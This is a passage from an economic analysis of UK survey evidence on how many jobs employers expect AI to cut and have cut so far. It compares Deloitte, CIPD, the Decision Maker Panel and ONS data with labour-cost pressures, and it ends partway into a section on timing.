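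Some of the money spent on AI may achieve little. In the same week as Deloitte's survey, Multiverse, a London company that sells workplace training, published a report that found firms were spending more on AI tools without teaching their staff to use them. Its founder, Euan Blair, argued that almost no firms know what their staff can do with AI, and that their spending is wasted as a result (The Straits Times). Multiverse would profit if firms acted on this advice, but the argument is plausible. In the accounts department, clerks who don't trust the tool will match every invoice again by hand, so the firm will still need the four posts.

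Faster work doesn't always produce a financial return either. In Deloitte's *Enterprise AI Enters an ROI Reckoning* (2026), an American release, 81% of companies reported that AI had sped up decisions and execution, but the title describes the value they got from it as "uneven". A company that approves a marketing plan in two days instead of ten earns more only if the earlier launch brings in extra sales or the company pays for fewer hours of work.

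Pay rises can cancel out the saving as well. If headcount falls by 2.6% and average pay rises by 3%, the wage bill goes up by about 0.3%. British employers also faced higher minimum wages and employer taxes in 2025, when most CFOs expected operating margins to fall, according to Deloitte's *Rising costs weigh on business sentiment*. By the spring of 2026, CFOs were lowering their margin expectations again, according to Ian Stewart in Deloitte's *UK finance leaders confidence drops* (2026).

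Rising pay explains the October answers only if the CFOs were thinking about their total margin. A CFO who considered AI's effect separately should have answered that AI would help margins whenever it saved more than it cost, even if wages rose by more than the saving. The costs of AI and price competition can explain the answers in either case. Price competition also gives a firm reason to buy AI without expecting higher margins, since a firm without AI may have to match its rivals' lower prices without their lower costs.

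## How many jobs employers expect AI to remove

Bloomberg's report gives too little detail to convert Deloitte's 52% into a number of jobs. Other researchers have asked employers how large a cut they expect, and the most detailed answers imply that British firms expect AI to reduce their staff by about 1.4% over three years, or roughly 260,000 jobs.

### From firms to jobs

To find the effect on total employment, one multiplies each firm's share of all employees by its percentage change in staff, and adds up the results:

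change in total employment = Σ (firm's share of employment × firm's percentage change)

If companies employing 52% of the staff at large British businesses each cut 2% of their workforce because of AI, and the others cut nobody, employment at large businesses would fall by 0.52 × 2%, or 1.04%. The 2% is purely an assumption. Large businesses employed 11.2 million people in 2025, so this would be about 116,000 jobs.

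The example also assumes that the 52% of finance chiefs work at firms that employ 52% of staff, which may not be true. The next table shows how many of the 11.2 million jobs would be lost if both assumptions were changed.

| Share of staff at companies expecting cuts | Average cut of 0.5% | Average cut of 2% | Average cut of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17,000 | 67,000 | 168,000 |
| 52% | 29,000 | 116,000 | 291,000 |
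| 80% | 45,000 | 179,000 | 448,000 |

All nine results are compatible with 52% of companies expecting a reduction, and the largest is about 27 times the smallest. They leave out companies where AI adds jobs. If the companies with the other 48% of staff increased their headcount by 1% because of AI, the net loss in the first example would fall from 116,000 to 63,000.

### What executives in four countries expect

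*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing figures on how many jobs employers expect AI to remove. Nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia answered the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Macquarie University ran the Australian survey, and central banks helped recruit executives in the other three countries.

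Executives chose one of five answers about AI's effect on their own firm's employment over the next three years: a cut of more than 5%, a smaller cut, no impact, a smaller rise, or a rise of more than 5%. To calculate an average, the researchers counted the larger changes as 7.5% and the smaller ones as 2.5%. Outside Australia, they weighted each answer by the firm's employment, so larger firms counted for more.

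Most executives (63%) expected AI to have no impact on employment. Another 18% expected a small cut and 8% a large one, which leaves about 11% who expected AI to add jobs. On average, they expected AI to lower employment by 0.7% and raise productivity, measured as sales per employee, by 1.4%. The executives were not asked about output, so the researchers added the two averages to get a 0.8% rise in output.

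| Expected effect of AI over three years | Productivity | Employment | Output (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives, all four countries | +1.44% | −0.68% | +0.76% |
| Executives, US | +2.25% | −1.19% | +1.06% |
| Executives, UK | +1.86% | −1.36% | +0.50% |
| Executives, Germany | +0.87% | −0.06% | +0.81% |
| Executives, Australia | +0.92% | +0.05% | +0.96% |
| Employees, US | +0.92% | +0.45% | +1.37% |

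British executives expected the largest job cuts of the four groups, although American executives expected larger productivity gains from AI. The expected fall in British employment is nearly three-quarters the size of the expected productivity gain, compared with about half in the US and less than a tenth in Germany. So British firms expect to use AI mostly to produce about the same amount with fewer people. Yotzov and colleagues suggest that stricter labour regulation may explain the small effects in Germany and Australia.

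They translate the 0.7% into about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. That figure is probably too low on their own evidence. The 0.7% weights each country by its number of responses, and about 2,500 of the nearly 6,000 responses came from Germany, where executives expected almost no cuts. The US has more than 150 million workers, so a fall of 1.19% there alone would remove about 1.8 million jobs.

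The averages also depend on counting every large change as 7.5%, whether an executive expects to lose 6% of staff or 30%. If the large cuts averaged 15%, the four-country figure would be about −1.3% instead of −0.7%. The responses don't show whether 7.5% or 15% is closer to the true average.

### The British panel

The UK answers come from the Decision Maker Panel, a monthly survey that the Bank of England runs with academic partners. Researchers draw firms at random from those with ten or more employees, telephone them to confirm who the executive is, and send the questions online. The panel receives about 2,500 unpaid responses a month. Nearly two-thirds of respondents are finance chiefs, like the 66 in Deloitte's survey, but mostly at much smaller firms.

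Private businesses with ten or more staff employ about 19.2 million people, according to the Department for Business and Trade's figures for 2025. A 1.36% fall over three years would remove about 260,000 of those jobs, or 87,000 a year (about 0.45%) if the cuts came evenly. If companies with 52% of staff expected cuts, an average cut of 0.9% a year at those companies would produce the same annual rate. Deloitte's result is therefore compatible with quite small job losses.

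There is reason to expect larger cuts at the companies Deloitte surveyed. Yotzov and colleagues compared British firms in the same industry, holding constant features such as pay and recent growth, and found that a firm ten times the size of another expected AI to cut its employment by about half a percentage point more. By that estimate, a firm with 10,000 employees would expect a cut almost one percentage point larger than a firm with 100.

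The panel came to expect larger job losses from AI during 2025. Between February and April, British executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.8% over three years. By the following winter they expected a 1.4% fall. Their productivity forecast rose by less, from 1.5% to 1.9%, so the implied gain in output shrank slightly.

In January 2026 the researchers asked some of the British firms that expected a reduction how they would achieve it. The firms expected about two-thirds of it to come from hiring fewer people, and the rest from more existing employees leaving. If the same split applied to the 260,000, about 173,000 fewer people would be hired and 87,000 more would leave over three years. The question went to only half of that month's firms, and only to those expecting cuts, so the split is less certain than the total.

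Wholesale and retail firms expected AI to cut employment the most (2.0%), followed by hotels and restaurants (1.8%), although AI use was most common in finance and in professional and scientific services. Information and communications firms expected the largest productivity gain, 2.8%, but a cut in employment of only 1.3%. Wholesale and retail firms expected productivity to rise by 1.9%, about as much as they expected employment to fall, which implies almost no extra sales from AI. Hotels and restaurants expected a productivity gain of just 1.2%, which implies that AI would reduce their output. It is hard to see why they would buy a tool with that effect, so the answer categories may be too coarse for such small numbers, or executives may be counting cuts they would make anyway.

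Another result points to the second explanation. Firms that expected their overall workforce to grow ten percentage points faster in 2025 expected AI's effect to be about half a point milder. Growing firms may have more use for the time AI saves, but executives who already planned to shrink their workforce may also have found it natural to name AI as the reason.

The 260,000 figure is also not a forecast of national employment. The panel can't include firms that don't exist yet, some of which will be founded because of AI. The researchers didn't ask executives to predict how many jobs would be created if higher productivity lowered prices or raised pay and people then spent more elsewhere.

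### Other British forecasts

CIPD, the human resources (HR) body, asked more than 2,000 employers a question closer to Deloitte's. Its autumn *Labour Market Outlook* (2026) reports that 21% expected AI to reduce their headcount over the next 12 months, while 61% expected no difference. The more widely quoted figure of 25% covers only employers that knew their organisation used AI. Because 83% of employers had adopted AI, nearly all of the 21% were users, and employers without AI expected almost no cuts from it.

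Employers that had integrated AI deeply into their work were the most likely to expect it to reduce headcount, with 44% expecting cuts. They were also the most likely to expect AI to create jobs, though only 17% did.

A year earlier, 17% of all employers had expected AI to cut headcount. CIPD also asked those employers how large the cuts would be, and 26% of them, or about 4.4% of all employers, expected to lose more than a tenth of their workforce. If these employers were of average size, their cuts alone would reduce employment by at least 0.44% within a year, about as much as the Decision Maker Panel's forecast implies for all firms together. The HR staff who expected cuts in 2025 seem to have had larger ones in mind than the panel's executives did.

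There is less evidence from smaller firms. The British Chambers of Commerce's *Half of SMEs Using AI* describes an early 2026 survey of firms, about 94% of them small or medium-sized enterprises (SMEs, with fewer than 250 staff). Of the SMEs investing in AI training, 14% expected to have fewer staff over the next 12 months. About one SME in ten used bespoke AI, built or adapted for the firm, and these firms were more likely to expect reductions than users of generic tools. Bharier, Etheridge and Morais use the same survey in *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs* and find that most users rely on generic tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot. They warn against assuming that a firm intends to keep the staff it trains.

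The consultancy Accenture got a figure close to Deloitte's when it asked British business leaders a very different question. Around half expected AI to cause net job losses across the economy over the next decade, up from a third two years earlier, according to The Star's *Half of UK executives think AI will mean fewer jobs* (2026). An executive could expect that and still plan to expand their own company. Almost 40% expected AI to reduce demand for entry-level roles, about twice the earlier share.

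In the table, quotation marks show a question's exact wording, and the other entries in that column paraphrase the reported result. The Straits Times printed Deloitte's percentage but not the question Deloitte asked.

| Survey | Sample | Respondents | Firm size | Horizon | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Q3 2026 | 66 | CFOs | Large | 1 year | Will AI reduce your headcount? | 52% expect a cut |
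| CIPD, autumn 2026 | Over 2,000 | Employers (in 2025, senior HR staff and decision-makers) | All sizes | 1 year | Will AI reduce, increase or make no difference to headcount? | 21% expect a cut; 25% where respondents know AI is in use |
| Decision Maker Panel, winter 2025–26 | Panel with about 2,500 responses a month | Mostly CFOs | 10 or more staff | 3 years | "how do you expect this to affect your number of employees" | Average change of −1.36% |
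| British Chambers of Commerce, early 2026 | About 94% SMEs | Firms | Mostly under 250 staff | 1 year | Do you expect headcount reductions? | 14% of SMEs investing in AI training expect a cut |
| Accenture, 2026 | UK executives | Business leaders | Not reported | 10 years | Will AI cause net job losses across the economy? | About half say yes |

Employers' overall staffing plans, which cover much more than AI, were mildly positive. In CIPD's autumn 2026 round, the share of employers planning to increase staff levels over the next three months was 10 percentage points higher than the share planning to reduce them. The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) also reports that employment intentions improved modestly across a range of business surveys.

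### Why one survey gives 25% and another 52%

The CIPD and Deloitte figures both come from autumn 2026 and look one year ahead, but Deloitte's is twice the CIPD's 25%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because even the lower end of the confidence interval around Deloitte's result, about 40%, is far above the CIPD figure.

Company size explains part of the gap. In 2025, CIPD found that 26% of large private employers expected AI to reduce headcount, compared with 17% of all private employers. A similar difference in 2026 would raise CIPD's 21% for all employers to about 30%. Many of the companies Deloitte surveyed are also far bigger than a typical large employer, and the Decision Maker Panel suggests that expected cuts keep growing with size. CIPD also surveys the public sector, but this doesn't help explain the gap, since public employers were slightly more likely than private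 ones to expect cuts in 2025.

Deloitte's companies may also use AI more heavily than CIPD's. If all 66 had integrated it deeply, the gap between the surveys would almost disappear, because the 44% among CIPD's most advanced users is well within Deloitte's margin of error. It seems doubtful that all of them had, since only 15% of large private employers in CIPD's survey had done so, and two-thirds of Deloitte's CFOs put their company just a quarter of the way through the change they expect. But a company a quarter of the way towards a very ambitious goal may be ahead of most employers.

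The respondents' jobs could also affect their answers. A finance chief may have budgeted for a saving that an HR manager knows is unrealistic because the team is already short of people. For CIPD's 2025 survey, the polling company YouGov questioned 2,019 senior HR professionals and decision-makers online and weighted their answers to represent all UK employers by size, sector and industry.

The Decision Maker Panel offers only a rough check on this explanation. If the mix of large and small cuts was the same in Britain as in the four countries together, the panel's British average of −1.36% implies that between a third and a little over two-fifths of respondents, weighted by employment, expected a cut. The lower figure applies if nobody expected an increase, and the higher one if increases were as common as in the four countries. The panel, made up mostly of finance chiefs, thus seems to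 have been more inclined to expect cuts than CIPD's employers. But its members were looking three years ahead, and weighting by employment gives large firms more influence, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of being a CFO.

Several other explanations can't be tested with the published results. CFOs with an AI programme may have been more willing to answer Deloitte, and some may have been thinking of staff abroad. The answer options could also matter, because people are more likely to choose "no difference" when a questionnaire offers it. If Deloitte's 52% were a net balance, the gap would be wider. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask the finance chief and the HR director of the same companies the same question. For now, company size and heavier use of AI look like the most plausible reasons for much of the gap, but how much they explain is unknown.

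### Should employers or employees have more weight?

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 American employees in December 2025, who on average expected AI to raise employment at their firms by about 0.5% over three years. The paper's abstract compares this with the 0.7% cut that executives in four countries expected. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary from NBER, the American research organisation that published the paper, makes the fairer comparison with US executives, who expected a 1.2% cut. The researchers did not ask British employees for a forecast.

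Employees usually don't know which vacancies their employer intends to leave unfilled. British firms expect most of the reduction to come from lower recruitment, so many employees could work for a shrinking company without seeing any dismissals. The American sample also included only people who had worked for pay in the previous week, so it left out jobseekers, who would notice a fall in recruitment first.

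Yotzov and colleagues compared about 40,000 of executives' forecasts of a firm's employment over the coming year with the actual outcomes, and concluded that the two matched closely. The forecasts predicted the direction of change well, but each extra percentage point of expected growth went with only about half a point of actual growth, so executives who expected large changes tended to see smaller ones. Forecasting total employment over one year is also a more familiar task than isolating the effect of a new technology over three.

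Their forecasts about AI have been less accurate so far. In a global survey by the consultancy McKinsey in 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce headcount at their organisation within a year. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) reports that only 14% saw a reduction in that time. If Deloitte's CFOs overestimated to the same degree, AI would reduce headcount at about 23% of their companies. Their forecast may prove more accurate, because AI systems have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025 and some of the reductions expected then may still be coming. The share of McKinsey's respondents who expect a reduction in the coming year has risen to 39%.

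One reason to listen to employees is that they know the work. A claims handler can tell which cases the software gets wrong and how long the corrections take. British executives in the Decision Maker Panel used AI for an average of 1.4 hours a week, and a quarter didn't use it at all. British employees reported using it for about two hours. The difference is small, and almost disappears in the US, but employees use the tools on the tasks that AI is expected to take over. They also have a strong reason to hope that their own jobs are safe, however.

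Employers' forecasts deserve more weight when they cover a firm's headcount over the next year, because executives can carry out their own plans even if the software disappoints. The size of the changes they predict should be discounted, perhaps by about half, given how such forecasts have turned out. Employers' advantage is smaller over three years, because the result will depend more on whether the tools can do the work, and a company that cut too many jobs will have had time to hire again.

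## What firms say AI has done to their headcount so far

Far fewer British firms say that AI has reduced their headcount than expect it to. The best evidence comes from the Business Insights and Conditions Survey (BICS), a voluntary survey that the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) weights to represent the business population. The ONS published the most detailed results in July in *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026). No more than about 7% of firms using AI in any size band said it had reduced their headcount.

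### How many firms use AI, and how much

Among firms with ten or more employees, the share using at least one AI technology rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026. The share was 49% among firms with 250 or more employees. By industry, it ranged from 13% in construction to 58% in information and communication.

Most of this use was light. The average adopter used 1.6 AI technologies in June 2026, up from 1.4 in 2023. Only 10% of adopters with ten or more staff said they used AI extensively, and the ONS had not asked about this before, so there is no earlier figure. Adopters include firms where one person drafts emails with a chatbot as well as firms that have rebuilt their call centres around AI.

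Adoption is much higher in other surveys. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov and colleagues put it at 71% of UK firms, and CIPD found that 83% of employers had adopted AI. The gap is partly due to staff using AI tools on their own initiative. An HR manager who knows about this may tell CIPD that the organisation uses AI, while a colleague filling in the BICS form ticks none of the technologies listed. A broader definition of adoption also affects the headcount results, because it includes more light users, who are less likely to have cut posts.

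### What adopters report

Around half of the firms in each size band told ONS that AI had not affected their headcount. Just under 7% of medium-sized firms reported a reduction, as did a slightly smaller share of small firms. Many of the others answered "not sure" or "not applicable".

About three in five firms that have adopted AI use it to improve business operations, the most common use. Of these firms, 6% reported a fall in headcount, 1% a rise and 63% no change. The other 30% presumably answered "not sure" or "not applicable", which the published chart omits. Among the firms that gave a definite answer, about 9% reported a fall and 90% no change. Firms using AI for other purposes were less likely to report a fall.

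Around 10% of businesses said they had automated or replaced roles with AI, slightly more than the share that reported a lower headcount. The ONS listed automating or replacing roles as one of several ways to bring AI skills into a workforce, so the two results may not cover the same firms. A firm can also replace a role without reducing its headcount, for example by moving an invoice clerk to credit control.

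### Why the published figures are 4%, 6% and 7%

News reports and official bulletins give different percentages for headcount reductions, some of which are forecasts. In the table, "adopters" are firms that use at least one AI technology.

| Figure | Date | Which firms | What they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | September 2025 | Adopters of all sizes | AI has reduced headcount |
| 7% | September 2025 | Firms planning to adopt AI within three months | AI will reduce headcount |
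| 4% | December 2025 | Adopters of all sizes | AI has reduced headcount |
| 5% | December 2025 | Firms planning to adopt AI within three months | AI will reduce headcount |
| 6% | June 2026 | Firms using AI to improve operations | AI has reduced headcount |
| Just under 7% | June 2026 | Medium-sized adopters | AI has reduced headcount |

The September figures come from ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2025), and the December ones from ONS's *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026). Much of the difference between the 4% and the 7% in the table, which are nine months apart, may be due to firm size. The 4% includes firms with fewer than ten employees, some of which have no headcount to reduce. There are so many of these firms that they strongly affect any average across all sizes. The autumn 2026 figure, reported as 6% of adopters with ten or more staff,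 also excludes them.

The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* puts the 4% next to the rise in adoption from 12% to 35%. These figures may not be comparable, because the adoption figures cover only firms with ten or more staff, while the 4% matches the earlier results for firms of all sizes.

The table's percentages are shares of firms that use AI or plan to, not of all firms. In December 2025, 25% of businesses used AI and 4% of those reported a reduction in headcount, so about 1% of all businesses reported one. For firms with ten or more staff in 2026, the same calculation gives about 2%. If adoption spreads, the number of firms with reductions can grow even if the share of adopters reporting one stays at 4%.

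### What the figures leave out

Like Deloitte's survey, BICS counts firms, not jobs, so its published percentages are compatible with very different job losses. Suppose AI adopters employ half of the 19.2 million people who work in businesses with ten or more staff. If the adopters reporting reductions employ 6% of that half and cut 5% of their staff on average, about 29,000 jobs are lost. If they are mostly big companies and employ 30% of that half, the same 5% cut removes 144,000 jobs.

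The "not sure" answers are a bigger problem at large companies, which were also much more likely to be unsure how extensively they used AI. The person who fills in the form at a company with 40 departments may not know whether the customer service team left three vacancies open because of a chatbot. "Not applicable" is an odd answer from a firm that uses AI, unless the firm is a sole trader with no staff.

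Even a well-informed respondent may miss a post that the company never advertised. If someone resigns from a team of ten and the other nine can cope with the help of AI, the manager may not ask for a replacement. Nobody has been dismissed, and nobody has recorded a decision to replace a person with software. Surveys could therefore miss much of AI's effect if firms shrink mainly by hiring less. Respondents can also overstate the effect by crediting AI with cuts that the company would have made anyway.

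Firms can lose work because of AI that somebody else uses. For example, a translation agency may have to shrink if its clients switch to automatic translation. BICS asks firms that have adopted AI about the effects of their own AI, so if the agency doesn't use any, its lost jobs won't appear in the results.

BICS also excludes finance and insurance, public administration, and state-funded education and health. The exclusion of finance matters because 37% of employers in that industry told CIPD in autumn 2025 that they expected AI to reduce their headcount within a year, more than twice the private-sector average. Only 26.7% of the businesses that received the June 2026 questionnaire responded.

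### Other surveys of the recent past

Executives in other surveys mostly report no effect either. Nine in ten of those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues in four countries said that AI had not affected employment at their own firm over the previous three years. About 31% of the firms in the sample didn't use AI. Even if every executive who reported an effect worked at a firm that did, they would make up only about one in seven of the executives at such firms, and the effect could have been a rise or a fall in employment.

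The British Chambers of Commerce survey of early 2026, whose forecasts were described earlier, also asked about the past year. IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) reports that 95% of SMEs using AI had seen no impact on the size of their workforce, and 86% said job roles hadn't changed. At most 5% of these SMEs can have seen AI reduce their workforce, which is close to the BICS results, even though only half of adopters in BICS reported no effect. That lower share seems to come mainly from respondents who gave no definite answer.

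By contrast, a survey by the investment bank Morgan Stanley of organisations in five sectors that had used AI for at least a year found that AI had caused a net loss of 8% of jobs at the British ones, more than in the other countries surveyed. ITPro's *Business leaders are using AI as a "license to reduce headcount"* adds that the British organisations reported an 11.5% rise in productivity. If productivity here means output per worker, their output rose by only about 2.6%, so they used most of the gain to employ fewer people.

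Morgan Stanley's average loss of 8% can't be typical of British firms that use AI. About 6% of adopters reported a reduction to the ONS, so if all adopters were the same size, the average loss would be only 6% even if those firms had dismissed their entire workforce. Both surveys could be right if the cuts are concentrated in very large companies, or among those that told the ONS they weren't sure, but it's more likely that Morgan Stanley surveyed an unusual group. Its result may still indicate what can happen at firms that have used AI for longer and more heavily than most.

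### Last year's forecasts against the record

CIPD surveyed employers between 19 September and 14 October 2025 about how they expected AI to affect their headcount over the following 12 months, a period that has now ended. Across all employers, 17% expected a reduction, 6% an increase and 49% no difference. Among large private employers, 26% expected a reduction, compared with 7% of SMEs.

BICS is the closest check on those forecasts, although it surveyed different firms. The comparison requires restating the CIPD percentages as shares of employers that used AI. In autumn 2025, employees used AI at 82% of large private employers and 62% of SMEs. If nearly all the employers expecting a reduction used AI, about 32% of large AI users and 11% of SME users expected one.

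| Private employers using AI | Expected a reduction within a year (CIPD, autumn 2025) | Reported a reduction (BICS, June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Large (250 or more staff) | About 32% | No more than about 7% |
| SMEs | About 11% | Just under 7% of medium-sized firms, slightly fewer small ones |

The ONS gives no exact figure for large firms in its text, but says reductions are most evident among medium-sized ones, so the share at large firms should be no higher than 7%. The SMEs' forecast was fairly close to what similar firms later reported. The forecast by large employers, which are the most like the companies in Deloitte's survey, was more than four times too high. If Deloitte's CFOs were wrong by the same factor, AI would reduce headcount at about seven or eight of their 66 companies instead of 34.

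That calculation is rough. The BICS reading came about nine months after the forecast, so some of the expected reductions still had time to happen. But if they had come at an even pace, about 24% of large AI users would have reported one by June. The BICS question also has no 12-month limit, so the results include any reductions firms made before CIPD asked its question, which should make the forecast look more accurate.

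The missing finance firms don't explain much of the gap. Finance firms made up about 9% of CIPD's private sector respondents, and leaving them out would lower the share of private employers expecting a reduction from 17% to about 15%. The "not sure" answers could explain more. If 30% of large adopters gave no definite answer and a third of those had cut headcount because of AI, the true share would be about 17%, which is half of the forecast.

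In September 2025, 7% of firms in BICS that were about to adopt AI expected it to reduce their headcount, and three months later 4% of adopters in the survey reported a reduction. Most of those adopters had already been using AI in September, so they were not the firms that had made the forecast. But the firms about to adopt AI made much more modest predictions than CIPD's large employers did, perhaps because they had a particular tool in mind and knew what it could do.

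In McKinsey's global survey, 32% of respondents expected a reduction in headcount and 14% later saw one. Together with the British comparison, this suggests that about two to five times as many organisations have so far predicted AI job cuts as have reported them. Among SMEs, predictions were closer to reported cuts. None of these comparisons covers the size of the cuts, so they can't show whether employers also overestimated the number of jobs that would be cut.

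### Do employers overpredict, or do the effects arrive late?

One explanation is that employers overestimate how much AI will let them cut. A tool that does well in a supplier's demonstration or a trial in one team may work badly on difficult cases elsewhere, and saving time doesn't always mean needing fewer posts. In CIPD's autumn 2026 survey, 62% of employers using AI said it had improved job performance, but only 10% said by a lot. If most employers are getting small improvements, that would help explain why few have found whole posts to remove.

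Expectations have also kept rising, although firms' own reports give little support for them. The share of employers expecting AI to reduce headcount within a year rose from 17% in autumn 2025 to 21% a year later. About one in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen AI affect employment in the past three years, but nearly four in ten expected it to do so in the next three.

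The other explanation is that the cuts are coming, but later than employers expected. Adoption has nearly tripled since 2023, so about two-thirds of the firms using AI in June 2026 had started within the previous three years, and many probably within the last year. These firms have had little time to reorganise departments or wait for people to leave. CIPD describes AI use at 40% of employers as "ad hoc and experimental", and two-thirds of the CFOs Deloitte surveyed thought their company was only a quarter of the way through the change they expect.

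Firms seem to adopt AI more slowly than they plan to. In September 2025, about 13% of businesses said they would adopt some form of AI within three months. By late December, the share using AI had risen only two percentage points, from 23% to 25%, according to the ONS. Some of the 13% may have been existing users adding another tool, but it is unlikely that nearly all of them were. Delays in adoption would also delay any job cuts that depend on it.

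AI systems are also improving quickly. A company that had already removed posts by June 2026 probably chose its software in 2025, so the effects reported so far mostly reflect older, weaker tools. Bharier and colleagues expect small firms to restructure as bespoke AI becomes more common. Morgan Stanley's result also fits this explanation, since it surveyed only organisations with at least a year's experience of AI.

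Both explanations are probably partly true, and later rounds of BICS could help to separate them. If the effects are merely late, firms that have used AI extensively for two or three years should report many more reductions than recent adopters. If employers overpredict cuts, the share of firms reporting reductions should stay low even among heavy users. ONS now asks how extensively firms use AI, so it could publish headcount results for heavy and light users separately.

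The distinction matters less for a one-year forecast. An employer who expected AI to reduce headcount by autumn 2026 but makes the cut in 2028 was right about the technology and wrong about the year. So whichever explanation is correct, the past record is a reason to doubt that AI will reduce headcount at 52% of the companies in Deloitte's survey by autumn 2027. It is a much weaker reason to expect small effects over five or ten years, because few of the firms in these surveys have used AI heavily for long.

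## Whether AI or other pressures explain Britain's weak hiring

Weak demand and the rising cost of employing people probably explain more of Britain's weak hiring than AI does. Vacancies began to fall in 2022, before many employers used AI, and shops, hotels and restaurants account for many of the recent job losses. The best evidence that AI has reduced hiring comes from junior posts in high-wage occupations.

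### The labour market in autumn 2026

The unemployment rate was 4.6% in July to September 2026, down from 5.0% a year earlier, according to the House of Commons Library (2026), Parliament's research service. Vacancies fell too, as The Irish Times' *UK unemployment falls to lowest in a year but vacancies slide* (2026) had reported in October. There were 690,000 in August to October, down from 702,000 in the summer, which ONS (2026) noted was the lowest level since 2014 outside the pandemic.

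The official measures of employment disagree about whether more people are in work than a year ago.

| Measure | What it counts | Latest level | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payrolled employees | Employees in tax records | About 30.2 million | −90,000 (to July–September 2026) |
| Workforce jobs | Jobs, mainly from business surveys | 36.7 million | +61,000 (to June 2026) |
| Labour Force Survey | People in work, from a household survey | 34.6 million | +427,000 (to July–September 2026) |

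The ONS has improved its household survey, which now gets more responses from people with jobs, so part of the 427,000 increase probably reflects better measurement. The ONS considers the payroll data the most reliable measure of employees, though they leave out the self-employed. They show a fall of about 0.3%. Public sector employment rose by 33,000 in the year to June, so private firms' payrolls probably fell by more than the total.

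Young people have fared much worse. In May 2026, Work Foundation's *Youth unemployment rises to highest level in more than a decade* (2026) put youth unemployment at 14.7%, and FE News (2026) reported that 22.7% of young jobseekers had been looking for more than a year. In November, 959,000 people aged 16 to 24 were not in education, employment or training (NEET), according to Business Quarter's *Youth employment challenges persist despite quarterly improvement* (2026).

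### What "jobless growth" means

In a report printed in The Straits Times, Bloomberg linked the Deloitte survey to Britain's "jobless growth", in which output grows but the number of people in work doesn't. Bloomberg said Britain was growing much faster than its European peers while long-term unemployment rose, and attributed this combination to AI and high employment costs.

Jobless growth means output per worker is rising. AI could cause this, but so could new machinery, longer hours or a change in the mix of surviving firms. For example, if a restaurant closes and a software company expands without hiring, average output per worker rises even if nobody works differently.

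Something like this may be happening. Jobs in hospitality and retail fell by 140,000 over the past year, according to Helen Gray, chief economist of the Learning and Work Institute, quoted in *Labour Market Briefing* (Vigar, 2026). That is more than the total fall in payrolled employees, so if the figures are comparable, the rest of the economy added staff. Calling the growth "jobless" also depends on the payroll data. If the household survey were right, employment would have grown by more than 1%.

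### The rising cost of an employee

In April 2025 the government raised employers' National Insurance, a tax on wages, from 13.8% to 15%. It also lowered the annual pay at which the tax starts from £9,100 to £5,000. For an employee on £30,000, the employer used to pay £2,884 a year (13.8% of £20,900). The employer now pays £3,750 (15% of £25,000), which is £866 more.

| Annual pay | Tax before | Tax after | Increase | Increase as a share of pay |
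|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000 | £124 | £750 | £626 | 6.3% |
| £20,000 | £1,504 | £2,250 | £746 | 3.7% |
| £30,000 | £2,884 | £3,750 | £866 | 2.9% |
| £60,000 | £7,024 | £8,250 | £1,226 | 2.0% |

The lower threshold accounts for most of the increase on a small salary, so the change affects part-time and low-paid jobs most. Employers can recover some of the cost by giving smaller pay rises, but not to staff on the minimum wage. For those staff, employers have to raise prices, accept lower profits or pay for fewer hours.

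The minimum wage for adults also rose that month, from £11.44 to £12.21 an hour. A full-time employee on that rate, working 37.5 hours a week, cost £24,131 a year in wages and National Insurance before April 2025 and £26,631 afterwards. The pay rise accounts for about 60% of that £2,500 (10.4%) increase. With inflation at around 3.5%, the real increase was nearly 7%. The National Institute of Economic and Social Research put the real increase for an entry-level job at about 7% when it counted changes to tax, minimum wages and employment rights together, according to The Independent's *Younger and lower-paid workers hit hardest by rising labour costs, figures show* (2026).

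Some very small firms escaped the tax rise because the government increased the allowance from £5,000 to £10,500 that eligible employers can deduct from their National Insurance bills. A café with three full-time staff on the minimum wage would have paid £468 in National Insurance before the change and nothing after it, but its wage bill would have risen by about £4,500.

The latest fall in vacancies, the largest since the start of the year, was nevertheless mainly at smaller firms, according to ONS's *Labour market overview, UK* (2026), published in October. These firms continued to suggest that higher labour costs may be stopping them from recruiting. This weakens the case that AI is the main cause, since large firms are the most likely to use it. Employers have a reason to complain about a tax they want the government to cut, but their account is consistent with the fall being mainly at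 smaller firms.

### Demand, uncertainty and employment law

Higher interest rates reduce hiring more slowly. The Bank of England raised its main rate from 0.1% in December 2021 to 5.25% in August 2023. Higher rates make a company's loan for a new warehouse more expensive and leave households with mortgages less to spend in shops. A company that expects lower sales has less reason to replace people who leave.

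Higher energy prices raise costs, particularly for manufacturers and restaurants, and leave customers with less to spend. Uncertainty can hold back hiring even if nothing bad happens. A company unsure about next year's orders can postpone recruitment for six months at little cost, whereas hiring people and then dismissing them is expensive. In July 2026, CFOs rated geopolitics at 68 out of 100 as a risk to business and energy prices or supply at 60, according to Deloitte. These ratings were down from 79 and 70 in the spring, so the pressures were easing by the time CFOs forecast job cuts in September.

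The Employment Rights Act protects workers against unfair dismissal sooner after they start a job, which makes it riskier to hire applicants with no work history. Employers may respond by hiring fewer of them or by using agency staff first. The Act became law only at the end of 2025, so it can't explain why hiring began to weaken.

Large companies also cited cost control more than AI. In Deloitte's July survey, a net 62% of CFOs said a general drive to control costs had reduced their graduate hiring over the past year. For the next year, a net 64% expected cost control to reduce it, and a net 47% expected AI to do so. With 58 respondents, the 17-point gap is equivalent to about ten CFOs.

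But cost control is a reason to hire fewer graduates, and AI is one way to manage without them, so a CFO who buys AI software in order to recruit fewer graduates could correctly name both. The result is better evidence that companies would be trying to save money on graduates even without AI than that AI plays a small part in how they do it.

### Which explanations fit the timing

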